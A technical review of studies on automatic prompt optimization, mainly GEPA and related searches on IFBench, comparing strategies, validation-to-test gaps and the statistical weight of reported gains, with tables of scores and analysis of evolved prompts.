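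The rise in the training gain somewhat exaggerates the pattern, because p1 selects the requests on which the choice of system prompt matters most. These have more room for improvement than the average request, so training on them would produce larger gains even without overfitting. The selection also complicates the test results, because sets of 16 or 4 random requests might have given different scores. GEPA was not run in this series, so the results don't show how quickly it would overfit with fewer requests.

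Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their variance formula covers only binary rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to searches that give half credit. Their task models are also small and from a single family, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They write, in describing the preliminary experiments, that test scores average four generated prompts, but the whole-number results suggest that each score in the final comparison comes from one prompt with one answer per request. If so, another run could easily move any of these scores by several requests, and the ranking of the training-set sizes is more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

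## Controlled experiments on what the rewriting model is shown

Two prompt optimizers usually differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A controlled experiment changes one part of the search and keeps the rest fixed. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) varied the examples that the reflection model reads before it rewrites a prompt. The model can learn what to fix from failed answers and what to leave alone from successful ones. It can also rewrite the prompt without seeing any answers.

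### Nine versions of one search

The search is modelled on GEPA. Qwen3.5-9B, an open nine-billion-parameter model, both answers the requests and rewrites the prompts. In each of 20 iterations, the search picks a parent prompt from the Pareto frontier, favoring prompts with higher validation scores, and runs it on 20 training requests. It then draws five groups of three results, and Qwen3.5-9B writes one new prompt for each group.

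Each of the five children then answers the three requests in its own group. The highest-scoring child among those that beat the parent on those requests goes on to full validation. If none beats the parent, the iteration adds no candidate.

| Strategy | What the reflection model sees | How a child reaches full validation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | Three failed answers | Best of five on the three-request check |
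| Natural mix | Three answers drawn at random | Same check |
| Balanced mix | Two failures and a success, or the reverse | Same check |
| No examples | No answers | The search takes the first draft unchecked |
| No examples plus check | No answers | Same check |
| Alternating | No answers and a natural mix by turns | Same check |
| Judge | Natural mix | The model reads the five children and picks one, which must then beat its parent |
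| No knowledge | Natural mix, with an instruction to leave out facts about the subject matter | Same check |
| With knowledge | Natural mix, with an instruction to include such facts | Same check |

Under every strategy, the reflection model also receives the current prompt and a short task description. Zhou and Cheng ran each strategy once on each of five datasets: two of competition mathematics, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), HotpotQA and IFBench. They then scored every final prompt three times on the test set and averaged the scores.

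The strategies ran for the same number of iterations but used different amounts of computation. On IFBench, an iteration with the usual check takes 135 rollouts if a child reaches full validation and 35 if none does.

### Scores on IFBench

Zhou and Cheng split IFBench's 300 requests into 100 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The plain baseline is the seed prompt, "Respond to the request." An answer's score is the share of the request's constraints that it meets.

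| Strategy | Test score | Test gain over seed | Validation gain over seed | Validation-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 30.0 | | | |
| No examples plus check | 36.5 | +6.5 | +16.0 | 9.5 |
| Balanced mix | 36.2 | +6.2 | +10.0 | 3.8 |
| Alternating | 34.5 | +4.5 | +11.0 | 6.5 |
| Natural mix | 32.5 | +2.5 | +10.0 | 7.5 |
| Failures only | 32.3 | +2.3 | +8.5 | 6.2 |
| Judge | 32.3 | +2.3 | +10.0 | 7.7 |
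| No knowledge | 32.0 | +2.0 | +12.0 | 10.0 |
| With knowledge | 30.5 | +0.5 | +9.0 | 8.5 |
| No examples | 29.5 | −0.5 | +9.5 | 10.0 |

Eight of the nine searches beat the seed prompt on the test. The top two are practically tied, differing by one correct answer in 300.

The natural-mix and judge searches returned the same prompt. Both found it in the first iteration and found nothing better in the next 19. Their scores of 32.5 and 32.3 are therefore two measurements of one prompt, and they don't show whether it is better to test the child prompts or to have a model judge them.

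All of these scores are low for this model. Qwen, which developed it, reports 64.5% on IFBench. The difference is probably mostly because Zhou and Cheng turned off the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering. Turning it off may also limit what a system prompt can achieve, because the model can then only draft and count in the answer itself, where a draft would break many of the constraints. Advice to check every constraint before answering may therefore do little.

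### Rewriting without examples

The best IFBench score came from a search in which the reflection model was shown no requests or answers. It was told, in the task description, that each request carries explicit constraints that a program can check, and that the assistant must satisfy all of them while still answering the request. The seed prompt mentions none of this. A model can write sensible advice from that description alone, so a zero-shot prompt containing the same description would have been a fairer baseline, but Zhou and Cheng did not test one.

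Examples help more when they reveal something that the seed prompt and the task description leave out. On LiveBench-Math, showing the rewriting model only failures raised the score from 34.0% to 67.7%, the largest gain in the study. Some of the benchmark's questions call for the chosen letter to be written five times. Judging by feedback quoted in one of the evolved prompts, the scoring program marked "EEEEE" wrong because the expected answer was "E". The failures-only and balanced-mix prompts both include an instruction to put a single letter in the answer box, and they scored at least 14 points higher than the rest. Part of their gain probably comes from accommodating this scoring quirk, which only the failures could reveal.

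*Lineage Is Memory* makes a similar comparison, with ten searches per condition. In the first condition, the search showed the rewriting model no results and kept the best of its drafts. In the second, the search showed the model four failures per round and built on the best prompt so far. On a public test of reasoning about negation, the first condition scored 89.7% and the second 91.0%. But on a task of routing support tickets to six queues, whose names the seed prompt left out, the scores were 0% and 92.5%. IFBench is more like the negation test, because each request already includes the requirements for the answer.

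The same experiments suggest that building on earlier prompts matters more than how many failures the rewriting model is shown. Across seven tasks, rewriting the best prompt so far beat always rewriting the seed by an average of 23.8 points. A search that always returned to the seed was still 15.7 points behind when the model was shown a summary of every failure, even though the search that built on its best prompt showed the model only four failures. All nine of Zhou and Cheng's strategies build on earlier prompts, so even in the no-examples searches the reflection model works from a prompt that has already scored well.

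In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) put deliberately wrong reference answers into the feedback. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic puzzles, with 30 searches per condition when they skipped validation and five when they included it. The wrong answers did not significantly reduce test accuracy on any of the three tasks. Asking the model to improve the prompt without giving it any data beat the default prompt on the science questions and arithmetic puzzles, though feedback did better than this on the logic and arithmetic puzzles.

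Melcer and colleagues think that optimization mostly adds general instructions, such as to reason step by step, and rarely uses a lesson from a particular question. But their tests could have missed modest harm from the wrong answers, because even with 30 searches per condition, each comparison had only a 79% chance of detecting a large effect.

More detailed feedback doesn't always help. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), test accuracy fell by 5.3 points when the optimizer was shown which answers its last edit had changed, and by 5.7 points when it wasn't.

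### What the three-request check adds

On IFBench, the no-examples search scored 29.5 without the check and 36.5 with it. The check changes two things at once, giving the search five drafts to choose from in each iteration and rejecting any draft that doesn't beat its parent.

Such a small test is unlikely to account for a seven-point gain. Both searches also score candidates on 100 validation requests, and Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between a prompt's gain on three requests and its gain on full validation. Access to five times as many drafts may have helped, but so may luck, since Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once. The check also raised the average score on the other four datasets, by between 0.4 and 5.4 points. The HotpotQA difference is noise, because both searches there kept the seed prompt. Melcer and colleagues found no significant improvement in their main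 comparison from choosing among three drafts on a validation set, although their tests were too small to rule out a moderate one.

Prompts drafted without examples often beat their parents, but this did not lead to good final prompts. Averaged over the five datasets, the no-examples search produced a prompt that beat its parent once every 3.4 iterations, compared with once every 3.2 for the failures-only search. Yet its average test gain was only 1.4 points, compared with 8.0 for failures-only. A parent from the Pareto frontier can be fairly weak overall, so a prompt that beats it isn't necessarily a new best prompt.

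### Successes, failures and facts

Showing the rewriting model a balanced mix of successes and failures beat showing it only failures by 3.8 points on IFBench. A plausible reason is that a model that sees only failures may remove advice that was working. But showing only failures did better by 5.4 points on LiveBench-Math and 1.3 on OlympiadBench, the other mathematics dataset. In *Lineage Is Memory*, searches that built on their best prompt scored 6.1 points lower when the rewriting model saw a random mix of successes and failures than when it saw only failures. Most of those tasks had hidden rules, and each success took the place of a failure that could have revealed another rule.

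Whether writing facts into the prompt helps also depends on the task. The with-knowledge strategy scored 6.2 points higher than the no-knowledge strategy on HotpotQA but 1.5 points lower on IFBench. *Lineage Is Memory* tested the effect of adding one sentence that told the rewriting model to copy every task-specific fact from the feedback into the prompt. When the task was to classify bank customers' messages and the seed prompt left out the category names, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 85.6%. On a translation task whose seed prompt already listed the possible answers, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 59.2%. GEPA's standing request for niche information is therefore probably more useful on tasks with hidden labels than on IFBench.

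### Large validation gains, small test gains

IFBench had the largest average validation-to-test gap of the five datasets. These are averages over the nine strategies, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Validation gain | Test gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 10.7 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| GPQA | 4.9 | −1.7 | 6.5 |
| HotpotQA | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 1.8 | 4.4 | −2.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 12.7 | 15.4 | −2.7 |

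Prompt evolution raised validation scores on IFBench by more than ten points, but nearly three-quarters of that gain disappeared on new requests.

Zhou and Cheng call the gap descriptive because it doesn't identify the cause. Choosing the highest of many scores is one likely cause, and with 100 validation requests it could account for most of the IFBench gap. Advice that fits only the training and validation requests could also contribute.

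But the validation and test requests may differ in how much room they leave for improvement, and this can push the gap either way. On LiveBench-Math, the balanced mix gained 11.9 points more on the test than on validation. Selection by luck tends to make the validation gain larger, so something else must have outweighed it there.

All nine IFBench gaps are positive, but they are not independent evidence, because every search used the same validation and test requests and the same validation score for the seed prompt. If that score happened to be three points too low, all nine gaps would be three points too large.

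The validation score was still of some use for choosing among strategies. The no-examples search with the check had the highest gain on both validation and test, so choosing by validation score would also have selected the strategy with the best test score. This makes its 6.5-point test gain more credible than if it had ranked first only on test. The correlation between validation and test gains was 0.70 across all 45 searches. It was 0.61 for the nine IFBench searches alone, but only 0.30 when the top search is excluded from those nine.

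### New requests with familiar constraints

Zhou and Cheng's test set is held-out only in the weaker sense, because the training, validation and test requests all come from IFBench. The task description mentions "held-out constraint types", which is accurate when a model trains on data other than IFBench.

With 300 requests and 58 kinds of constraint, each kind appears in at least five requests on average. If five requests share a kind of constraint and the split is random, there is an 80% chance that a test request with that constraint shares it with at least one training request, and a 99% chance that it shares it with at least one training or validation request.

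This overlap makes the small test gains more surprising, because unfamiliar constraints can't explain much of the gap. It also means the 6.5-point gain is not evidence of better performance on new kinds of constraint. Gao and colleagues' results are more relevant to that question, because their searches trained on a different set of constraints.

### Counting the answers that changed

For each new prompt, Zhou and Cheng also report the share of the seed prompt's correct answers that became wrong and the share of its wrong answers that became correct. These rates come from the first of the three test evaluations and count an answer as correct only if it meets every constraint. The published percentages are possible only if 26 of the 100 answers passed with the seed prompt. The failures-only prompt broke 19.2% of those 26 (five answers) and fixed 16.2% of the other 74 (12 answers).

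| Strategy | Passes lost | Passes gained | Total passes | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 5 | 12 | 33 | 0.14 |
| Balanced mix | 3 | 9 | 32 | 0.15 |
| No examples plus check | 6 | 12 | 32 | 0.24 |
| Natural mix | 5 | 8 | 29 | 0.58 |
| Alternating | 6 | 8 | 28 | 0.79 |
| No examples | 11 | 11 | 26 | 1.00 |

None of these gains is statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of strategies tested. The no-examples prompt changed the most results (22), but the total stayed the same.

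Failures-only has the most full passes in this table, but its average score is about four points below the top two. It seems to have done unusually well in the first evaluation. It had 33 full passes there, and half credit can only add to a score, so it scored at least 33.0. Its average over all three evaluations was 32.3, so it averaged at most 32.0 in the other two. If it earned about four points of half credit in the first evaluation, as the seed apparently did, it averaged about 30 in the other two, the same as the seed.

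Averaging three evaluations reduces this kind of noise but doesn't remove it. Six of the nine HotpotQA searches kept the seed prompt, yet their three-evaluation averages ranged from 36.2% to 37.6%. Repeating evaluations also doesn't measure how much results vary between searches that use the same strategy. Chen and colleagues ran the default GEPA search five times on HoVer, and the best validation scores ranged from 38.3% to 44.0%. That 5.7-point range is almost as wide as the seven-point gap between Zhou and Cheng's best and worst strategies on IFBench.

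Zhou and Cheng's IFBench results are therefore some evidence that an evolved prompt can beat "Respond to the request.", but they don't establish how the strategies rank. Zhou and Cheng separate their descriptive results from claims that would need repeated searches. They also note that using one model in both roles may have affected the rankings, since it could have the same blind spots in each.

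### Choosing one example more carefully

Chen and colleagues' AdaGEPA makes a smaller change to the reflection model's input. It keeps two of the three training requests GEPA would have used and may replace the third with one that targets a weakness of the parent prompt. On IFBench, it looks for kinds of constraint that the parent often fails and picks a training request that contains one of them.

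Chen and colleagues ran five pairs of searches on IFBench, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model and GPT-5.1 as the reflection model. Under strict all-or-nothing scoring, the default search averaged 48.89% and AdaGEPA averaged 51.85%. AdaGEPA won three pairs and tied two. However, the averages correspond to 26.4 and 28.0 passes on only 54 validation requests. They are based on the best validation score from each search, with no separate IFBench test, so luck may have raised both.

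AdaGEPA replaced a request on only 18 of 123 occasions. Four of the resulting prompts passed the three-request gate, and only two beat their parents on full validation, though both set a new best score. Another version, which chose requests by the risk of failing any constraint, made more replacements but gained only 0.74 points over the default.

Good rewrites were rare in the default searches too. Of 135 rewrites, 28 passed the gate, ten beat their parents on full validation, and six set a new best score. Each search produced only about one new best prompt, so a single lucky rewrite can decide which method wins a pair.

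Chen and colleagues did use separate test data for a task in which the model tracks what a customer wants during a conversation. In the first five pairs of searches, AdaGEPA's final prompts got the complete answer right 3.46 points more often than the default's on services not used in the search. Five more pairs with the same configuration reduced the lead to 0.77 points, and in ten pairs with a slightly different configuration, AdaGEPA was 0.38 points behind.

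## Repeated runs against zero-shot prompts on other tasks

Most IFBench results come from one search per method, compared with a seed prompt that has almost no content. They don't show how often a search produces a better prompt than one that states the task clearly. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on other tasks by repeating whole searches and comparing each result with a zero-shot prompt.

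### Seventy-two searches with Claude Haiku

Zhang's team ran six optimizers on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model. The optimizers were APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder, a DSPy-style method, and their own method, PROSE. They did not test GEPA. Each search used 20 training questions and covered about 100 candidate prompts, and the test had 100 questions.

Of the 72 final prompts, 35 (49%) scored below the zero-shot prompt. If optimization made no difference, about half would score below it by chance, which is why the paper's title mentions a coin flip.

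The 49% failure rate combines results from HelpSteer2 with those from the other three tasks. On HelpSteer2, a dataset built around ratings of how helpful answers are, all six methods improved on the zero-shot prompt. If none of the 18 HelpSteer2 searches fell below the zero-shot prompt, all 35 failures came from the 54 searches on the other tasks, and the failure rate there would be 65%.

The 72 searches are not independent, however, because all 18 searches on a task are compared with the same zero-shot prompt. If that prompt happens to suit the test questions, all 18 will look worse by comparison. The percentage also doesn't reflect the size of each gain or loss. Someone who checks the final prompt on fresh questions can discard a bad one, so losing half the time would be acceptable if the wins were large.

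With Amazon's Nova Lite as the task model, the wins were small. This table gives the zero-shot score and each method's change from it, in points. The other three tasks are Feedback-Bench (judging answers), WildBench (real users' requests) and XSum (summarizing news articles).

| Prompt | Feedback-Bench | HelpSteer2 | WildBench | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | 80.4 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 73.5 |
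| APE | +0.7 | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| OPRO | +1.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| EvoPrompt | +0.6 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Promptbreeder | −0.2 | +2.1 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| DSPy-style | +0.6 | −1.6 | −4.4 | −0.2 |
| PROSE | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Fourteen of the 24 scores are below zero-shot, three are equal to it and seven are above. The average change is a loss of 0.35 points. All but two of the changes are within two points, and changes that small could easily be due to chance on a test of 100 questions.

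PROSE did no better than the simpler methods, although Zhang and colleagues had designed it to be more reliable. It splits a prompt into five parts (role, task, constraints, examples and format) and rewrites them separately. It ranks candidates with 30% of the weight on consistency and avoiding very bad answers. The team had good reason to want PROSE to do better, which makes the negative result more believable.

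### Whether two prompts need joint optimization

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the prompts in a two-agent pipeline affect each other. If they do, a search has to optimize them together. The team paired each of ten prompts for the first agent with each of ten for the second and scored all 100 pairs.

Suppose that one change to the first prompt adds three points and one change to the second adds two. If the prompts act independently, making both changes should add five. If it adds nine, the extra four points are an interaction. The analysis sums the squares of these discrepancies over all pairs:

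$$SS_{A\times B}=n\sum_{i,j}\left(\bar Y_{ij}-\bar Y_{i}-\bar Y_{j}+\bar Y\right)^2$$

Here $\bar Y_{ij}$ is the average score of the pair with first prompt $i$ and second prompt $j$, $\bar Y_i$ and $\bar Y_j$ are the averages for each prompt across all the prompts it is paired with, $\bar Y$ is the overall average, and $n$ is the number of questions. The analysis first subtracts each question's average score so that differences in question difficulty don't add noise.

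The interaction between the prompts was never significant in 18,000 evaluations, with all p-values above 0.52. This suggests that tuning each prompt separately usually loses little. But the test averages over 81 independent comparisons, so it could miss a single unusually good pair, which is all a search has to find. The result may also not apply to the two-call IFBench pipeline, where the second prompt has to repair the first one's output.

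### A format that the model can produce but doesn't

On HelpSteer2, the best method raised Claude Haiku's score from 68.0 to 74.8. Zhang and colleagues explain that this task rewards an output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. A prompt can get the model to use that format, whereas the other three tasks had no similar behavior for a prompt to elicit.

This explanation is based on the only success among four tasks, and the team proposed it after seeing the results. It also has to be specific to both the model and the task, because five of the six methods lowered Nova Lite's score on the same dataset. Nova Lite started 2.7 points above Haiku there, so it may already have used something closer to the right format.

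A revised version of *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (2026) keeps the same figures and adds a possible explanation, that instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) makes the model respond in much the same way however a prompt is worded. This can't be true of every task, because Gao and colleagues found that, on their instruction-following requests, the choice of system prompt made a larger difference than random variation. But their system prompts may have differed in content as well as wording.

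Giummarra and colleagues provide better evidence for the format explanation, because they checked the individual answers that changed. They compared four prompts on two task models: a one-line zero-shot prompt that states the task, the prompt that GEPA evolved from it, the one-line prompt with advice from SkillOpt added, and a hand-written prompt. The MATH-500 scores are the percentage of 250 problems answered correctly, and the HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the reference answers on 500 questions.

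| Benchmark and task model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0047 for DeepSeek and 0.0002 for Qwen), and both remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GEPA also beat the hand-written prompt by 3.6 points, or nine problems, with each model, in one of the few direct comparisons between evolved and hand-written prompts.

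With DeepSeek, GEPA's prompt fixed 18 answers and broke four. In 12 of the 18, the model had reached its 4,096-token limit under the one-line prompt before giving an answer. In the other six, it had given an equivalent answer in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106 degrees. Giummarra's team found no case in which the evolved prompt corrected a demonstrable mathematical mistake. DeepSeek may already have been able to solve these problems, so a higher token limit and a more tolerant scoring program might have removed much of the gain.

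The gain with Qwen looks different. GEPA's prompt fixed 22 answers and broke three, and each prompt lost only one answer to a timeout. Giummarra's team did not examine these answers in the same detail, so better mathematics may account for some of the fixes.

The whole Qwen experiment was run twice, including the searches. In the first run, GEPA raised the MATH-500 score from 80.4% to 85.2%, but 40 calls failed under the one-line prompt and 26 under GEPA's. Those 14 extra failures could account for up to 5.6 points, more than the 4.8-point gain. Only the second run therefore provides clean evidence for Qwen, and each DeepSeek result also comes from a single search.

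On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt. GEPA returned that prompt unchanged in both Qwen runs. The hand-written prompt was significantly worse with both models, so a longer, more careful prompt isn't always a stronger baseline. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned HotpotQA prompt, GEPA used 1,290 rollouts and returned that prompt unchanged.

### Applying the explanation to IFBench

IFBench requests already state their constraints, so a system prompt has no hidden format to reveal. If gains come from revealing a hidden format, they should be smaller on IFBench than on HelpSteer2 or MATH-500. This fits the results from Agrawal and colleagues, in which IFBench had the smallest gain of six benchmarks.

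But stating a constraint doesn't ensure that the model will satisfy it. A model that can write exactly 20 words may still add a friendly closing line and end up with 28, which a prompt could fix. However, a model that has to write its answer in one pass may be unable to follow a ban on neighbouring words with the same first letter, in which case no wording would help much.

The size of the possible gain depends on how many failures are of the first kind. One way to estimate this would be to collect, say, 16 answers to each request under the seed prompt. A better prompt could help with requests that sometimes pass, but would probably help less with those that never do. The check would be imperfect, because a prompt can also introduce a strategy that the model never tries on its own.

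The 49% failure rate in the coin-flip study is not an estimate for IFBench, because none of the study's four tasks consists of constraints that a program can check. The study's design would be easy to apply to IFBench, though. Running three or more searches per method and comparing each result with a one-sentence instruction to satisfy every constraint would show how often evolution improves on that instruction.

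### Can 20 questions detect two points?

Zhang and colleagues recommend a headroom test, which takes about ten minutes, before any full search. The user generates 10 to 20 candidate prompts, scores them on 20 held-out questions, and runs the full search only if the best one beats the zero-shot prompt by at least two points.

Twenty questions are too few to measure a two-point difference. If each answer either passes or fails, one question is worth five points, so the smallest possible improvement exceeds the threshold.

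Graded scores allow finer differences but remain noisy. In the DeepSeek searches, Giummarra and colleagues measured how much the difference between the chosen prompt and the seed varied from one question to the next. The smallest standard deviation was 18 points. With 20 questions, this gives a standard error of

$$\frac{18}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 4.0\text{ points}$$

Taking the best of several candidates adds more bias. Suppose ten candidates are exactly as good as the zero-shot prompt and share half the variance in their measured gains. The best of them would still look 4.4 points better on average, and would clear the two-point threshold about three times in four. Someone following the test would therefore run a search in most cases where a search can't help.

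Scores on the four tasks in the coin-flip study may vary less than this. But even for a single candidate chosen in advance, a two-point gain would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation were below about 4.6 points. With a standard deviation of 18 points, a test would need more than 600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain.

The threshold could itself rule out a task worth optimizing. APE, which also writes candidates and keeps the best, gained only 1.3 points on HelpSteer2 with Claude Haiku. Even a perfectly accurate headroom test that used similar candidates would have put HelpSteer2 below the threshold, although it was the one task where every method worked.

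A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary search, so the test may still be useful as a rough screen if the user checks the final prompt on more questions. Finding no gain among 20 candidates is also mildly informative, because luck alone would usually produce an apparent one.

### Twenty drafts on IFBench

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), a separate study from AdaGEPA, tested a procedure very similar to APE on IFBench. In both, a model drafts each prompt from a few random training examples, and the procedure keeps the draft with the highest validation score. Chen's procedure never analyzes failures or rewrites an earlier draft, so testing it measures how much a search can gain without evolution.

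The budget for IFBench was 620 rollouts, which corresponds to 20 drafts with 30 validation requests each. GEPA's budget was 3,593.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 38.61% | 48.13% |
| MIPROv2 | 38.61% | 51.19% |
| GEPA | 40.65% | 49.83% |
| Best of 20 drafts | 43.88% | 51.53% |

The best draft beat the baseline by 5.3 points with Qwen3-8B and 3.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini. It also beat GEPA, by 3.2 and 1.7 points respectively. Because the draft was produced without evolution, this suggests that evolution was not responsible for most of GEPA's gain on IFBench.

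These are single results, and the differences are small enough that chance could reverse some of them. The baseline here for Qwen3-8B, 38.61%, is the same score that Agrawal and colleagues reported for GEPA's evolved prompts with that model. When several runs of the drafting procedure were available, Chen reported the one with the best validation score. This is a fair way to choose a prompt, but it means more searching went into finding it.

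The validation scores were 88.3% and 96.7%, about 45 points above the test scores. Chen attributes such gaps mainly to picking winners on a small validation set, but that can explain only part of this one. If 20 drafts each had a true pass rate of 85% and were scored on 30 requests, the best draft's score would be about 12 points too high. If the study kept GEPA's data split, the validation requests had the easier training constraints, and the seed prompt would probably also have scored much higher on them than on the test requests.

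GEPA beat drafting by six points on HotpotQA and almost five on LiveBench-Math with GPT-4.1 Mini, though both methods averaged 61.14% over six benchmarks. Reading failed attempts may help more on tasks with several steps or hidden answer formats than on IFBench.

### Searches that made the prompt worse

The largest reported loss is in *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), a study of how the parts of a prompt optimizer interact. It tested GPT-4o mini on hard arithmetic word problems, with 30 for training and 50 for the test. GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0% over five searches, compared with 62.4% for the seed prompt. Singh concludes that GEPA had overfitted to the 30 training problems.

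The training scores don't fit that explanation. In the search that Singh details, GEPA's prompt solved only 40.0% of the training problems, not far above its average test score. The seed prompt had a much larger gap, scoring 33.3% in training and 62.4% on the test.

Harder training problems can't easily explain this, because GEPA's prompts should then have improved on the test as well. More likely, the experiment scored prompts differently inside and outside the search. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh gives the seed's accuracy as about 33%. If that is the right comparison, GEPA changed almost nothing. The experiment also used Singh's own version of GEPA, limited to three iterations, so the 28-point loss is weak evidence about the original method. On a second benchmark, of logic problems, GEPA and the seed both scored 79.2%.

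Two prompts that needed no search also beat the seed. A standard instruction to reason step by step scored 68.0%, and a hand-written prompt for mathematics scored 70.0%. This suggests that someone could have gained six to eight points without any training data.

*Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports another case in which GEPA lowered accuracy, this time from 23.81% to 13.50% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, starting from a deliberately defective seed prompt. The paper's own optimizer reached 87.57% from the same seed, so there was a great deal of room for improvement. A headroom test that detected this room would have been right to recommend a search, but GEPA's search would still have failed.

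### The case for optimizing before comparing models

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that leaving prompts alone can lead to the wrong choice of model, although the results so far may suggest doing so. Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt, but a company that builds a product will normally adjust the prompt to its chosen model. It should therefore compare models using a prompt optimized for each one.

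They tested five unnamed models from 2024 on three public datasets and five from the software company SAP. For each model and dataset, they optimized the instructions with TextGrad, using GPT-4o to criticize the prompt. They then compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed. The average was only 0.23.

On GSM8K, the optimized prompt raised the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, from 81.3% to 93.0% and from a tie for third place to first. In one example, the model had correctly worked out that 91 trees were left but ended its answer with "after 10 years". The scoring program took the last whole number as the result, so it recorded 10 as the answer. The optimized prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end. Here again, the model could produce the required format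 but didn't under the original prompt, so a comparison using that prompt would have underrated its arithmetic.

However, low values of tau exaggerate the effect of optimization. Before optimization, the five GSM8K scores lay between 80.7% and 85.0%, on a test of 300 questions with a standard error of about two points. Running the same prompts again could have changed much of that order. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization only once, so they can't separate the effect of optimization from random variation. An 11.7-point gain is too large to dismiss as noise, but many of the smaller changes in rank could be noise.

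The results on two of the datasets also need caution. The Text-to-SQL test used all 56 examples, including those used in the search. The published table repeats the GSM8K scores in the columns for optimized prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so the size of any gain there is unclear. On the other six datasets, optimization raised at least 22 of 30 scores, a much better result than in the coin-flip study. The starting prompts may explain part of the difference. The starting prompt for GSM8K asked for a step-by-step solution but didn't say how to present the final answer, and a zero-shot prompt that did might have produced much of the gain.

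For IFBench, the argument matters most when two models have close scores. An unstated format is less likely to cause a large reversal than on GSM8K. But models differ in habits such as adding an opening line, and the top models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were about one question apart. Their order could change with a system prompt fitted to each model, or with another run without a system prompt.

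## What evolved prompts say, which answers they change and whether they transfer

The text of an evolved prompt can show whether a search found general advice or rules that fit only some requests.

### GEPA's prompts for IFBench

Agrawal and colleagues published the best prompts from their runs. The IFBench pipeline starts with two seed prompts, one for answering and one for checking, that total 24 words. GEPA's prompts total about 230 words for Qwen3-8B and about 900 for GPT-4.1 Mini in the run with merging.

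The answering prompt for Qwen3-8B begins "Respond to the query by first repeating it word for word", and the first step of the checking prompt is the same rule. One of the IFEval constraints in the training data requires this kind of repetition, so the search seems to have turned a constraint from a few training requests into a rule for every request.

On IFBench, this rule could make a correct answer fail. The basil request from the first section is 22 words long, contains three numbers, and requires an answer with 15 to 25 words and exactly two numbers. If the model repeats the request before a correct 21-word answer, the result has 43 words and five numbers, so it fails both constraints under strict scoring. Loose scoring, which ignores the first line if that helps, might still accept it. On the training requests, repetition can help even when nobody asked for it, because repeating a request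 that lists required keywords puts those keywords in the answer.

Qwen3-8B nevertheless scored slightly higher with these prompts than with the seeds. The model may often have ignored the rule, or the scoring may not have penalized the repetition. MIPROv2's prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini also require the model to repeat every query, so two optimizers produced the same overgeneralized rule from the same training data. GEPA's prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini avoid the problem by requiring repetition only "if explicitly requested".

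| Kind of rule | GEPA's prompts for Qwen3-8B | GEPA's prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| General advice about constraints | Follow all constraints strictly | Find every constraint, satisfy all of them together, and review the answer at the end |
| Rules for particular constraints | Repeat the query; follow requirements for capitals or English | Repeat the query if asked; use a word or letter a minimum number of times; avoid forbidden words; put the answer in quotation marks |
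| Probable traces of single training requests | Check "Dockerfile syntax" | "at least 39 sentences"; advice on cures without a scientific basis |
| Phrases from GEPA's rewriting instruction | Include "niche or domain-specific factual information"; use a "generalizable strategy" | None obvious |

In the last row, Qwen3-8B, which apparently rewrote its own prompts, mistakenly copied phrases from GEPA's standing instruction into the prompt as orders to the task model. The two prompts also contradict each other, because the answering prompt recommends a generalizable strategy and the checking prompt warns against such strategies.

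Most of the rules for particular constraints match IFEval templates, which IFBench replaced with new ones. On the test, these rules add length and probably little else. Most of the general advice would fit in one sentence. Very little of either pair explains how to satisfy a difficult constraint, for example by numbering the sentences in a draft.

### How long the prompts grow

Agrawal and colleagues describe GEPA's prompts as compact compared with MIPROv2's, which contain up to four worked examples each. They report that GEPA's prompts are on average one-third shorter than MIPROv2's in one place and more than two-thirds shorter in another. But GEPA's IFBench prompts are about 10 times as long as the seeds for Qwen3-8B and almost 40 times as long for GPT-4.1 Mini. The paper also reports that optimizers with higher scores tend to produce shorter prompts. This doesn't show that shortening a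 prompt improves it, because the pattern could simply reflect which methods add worked examples.

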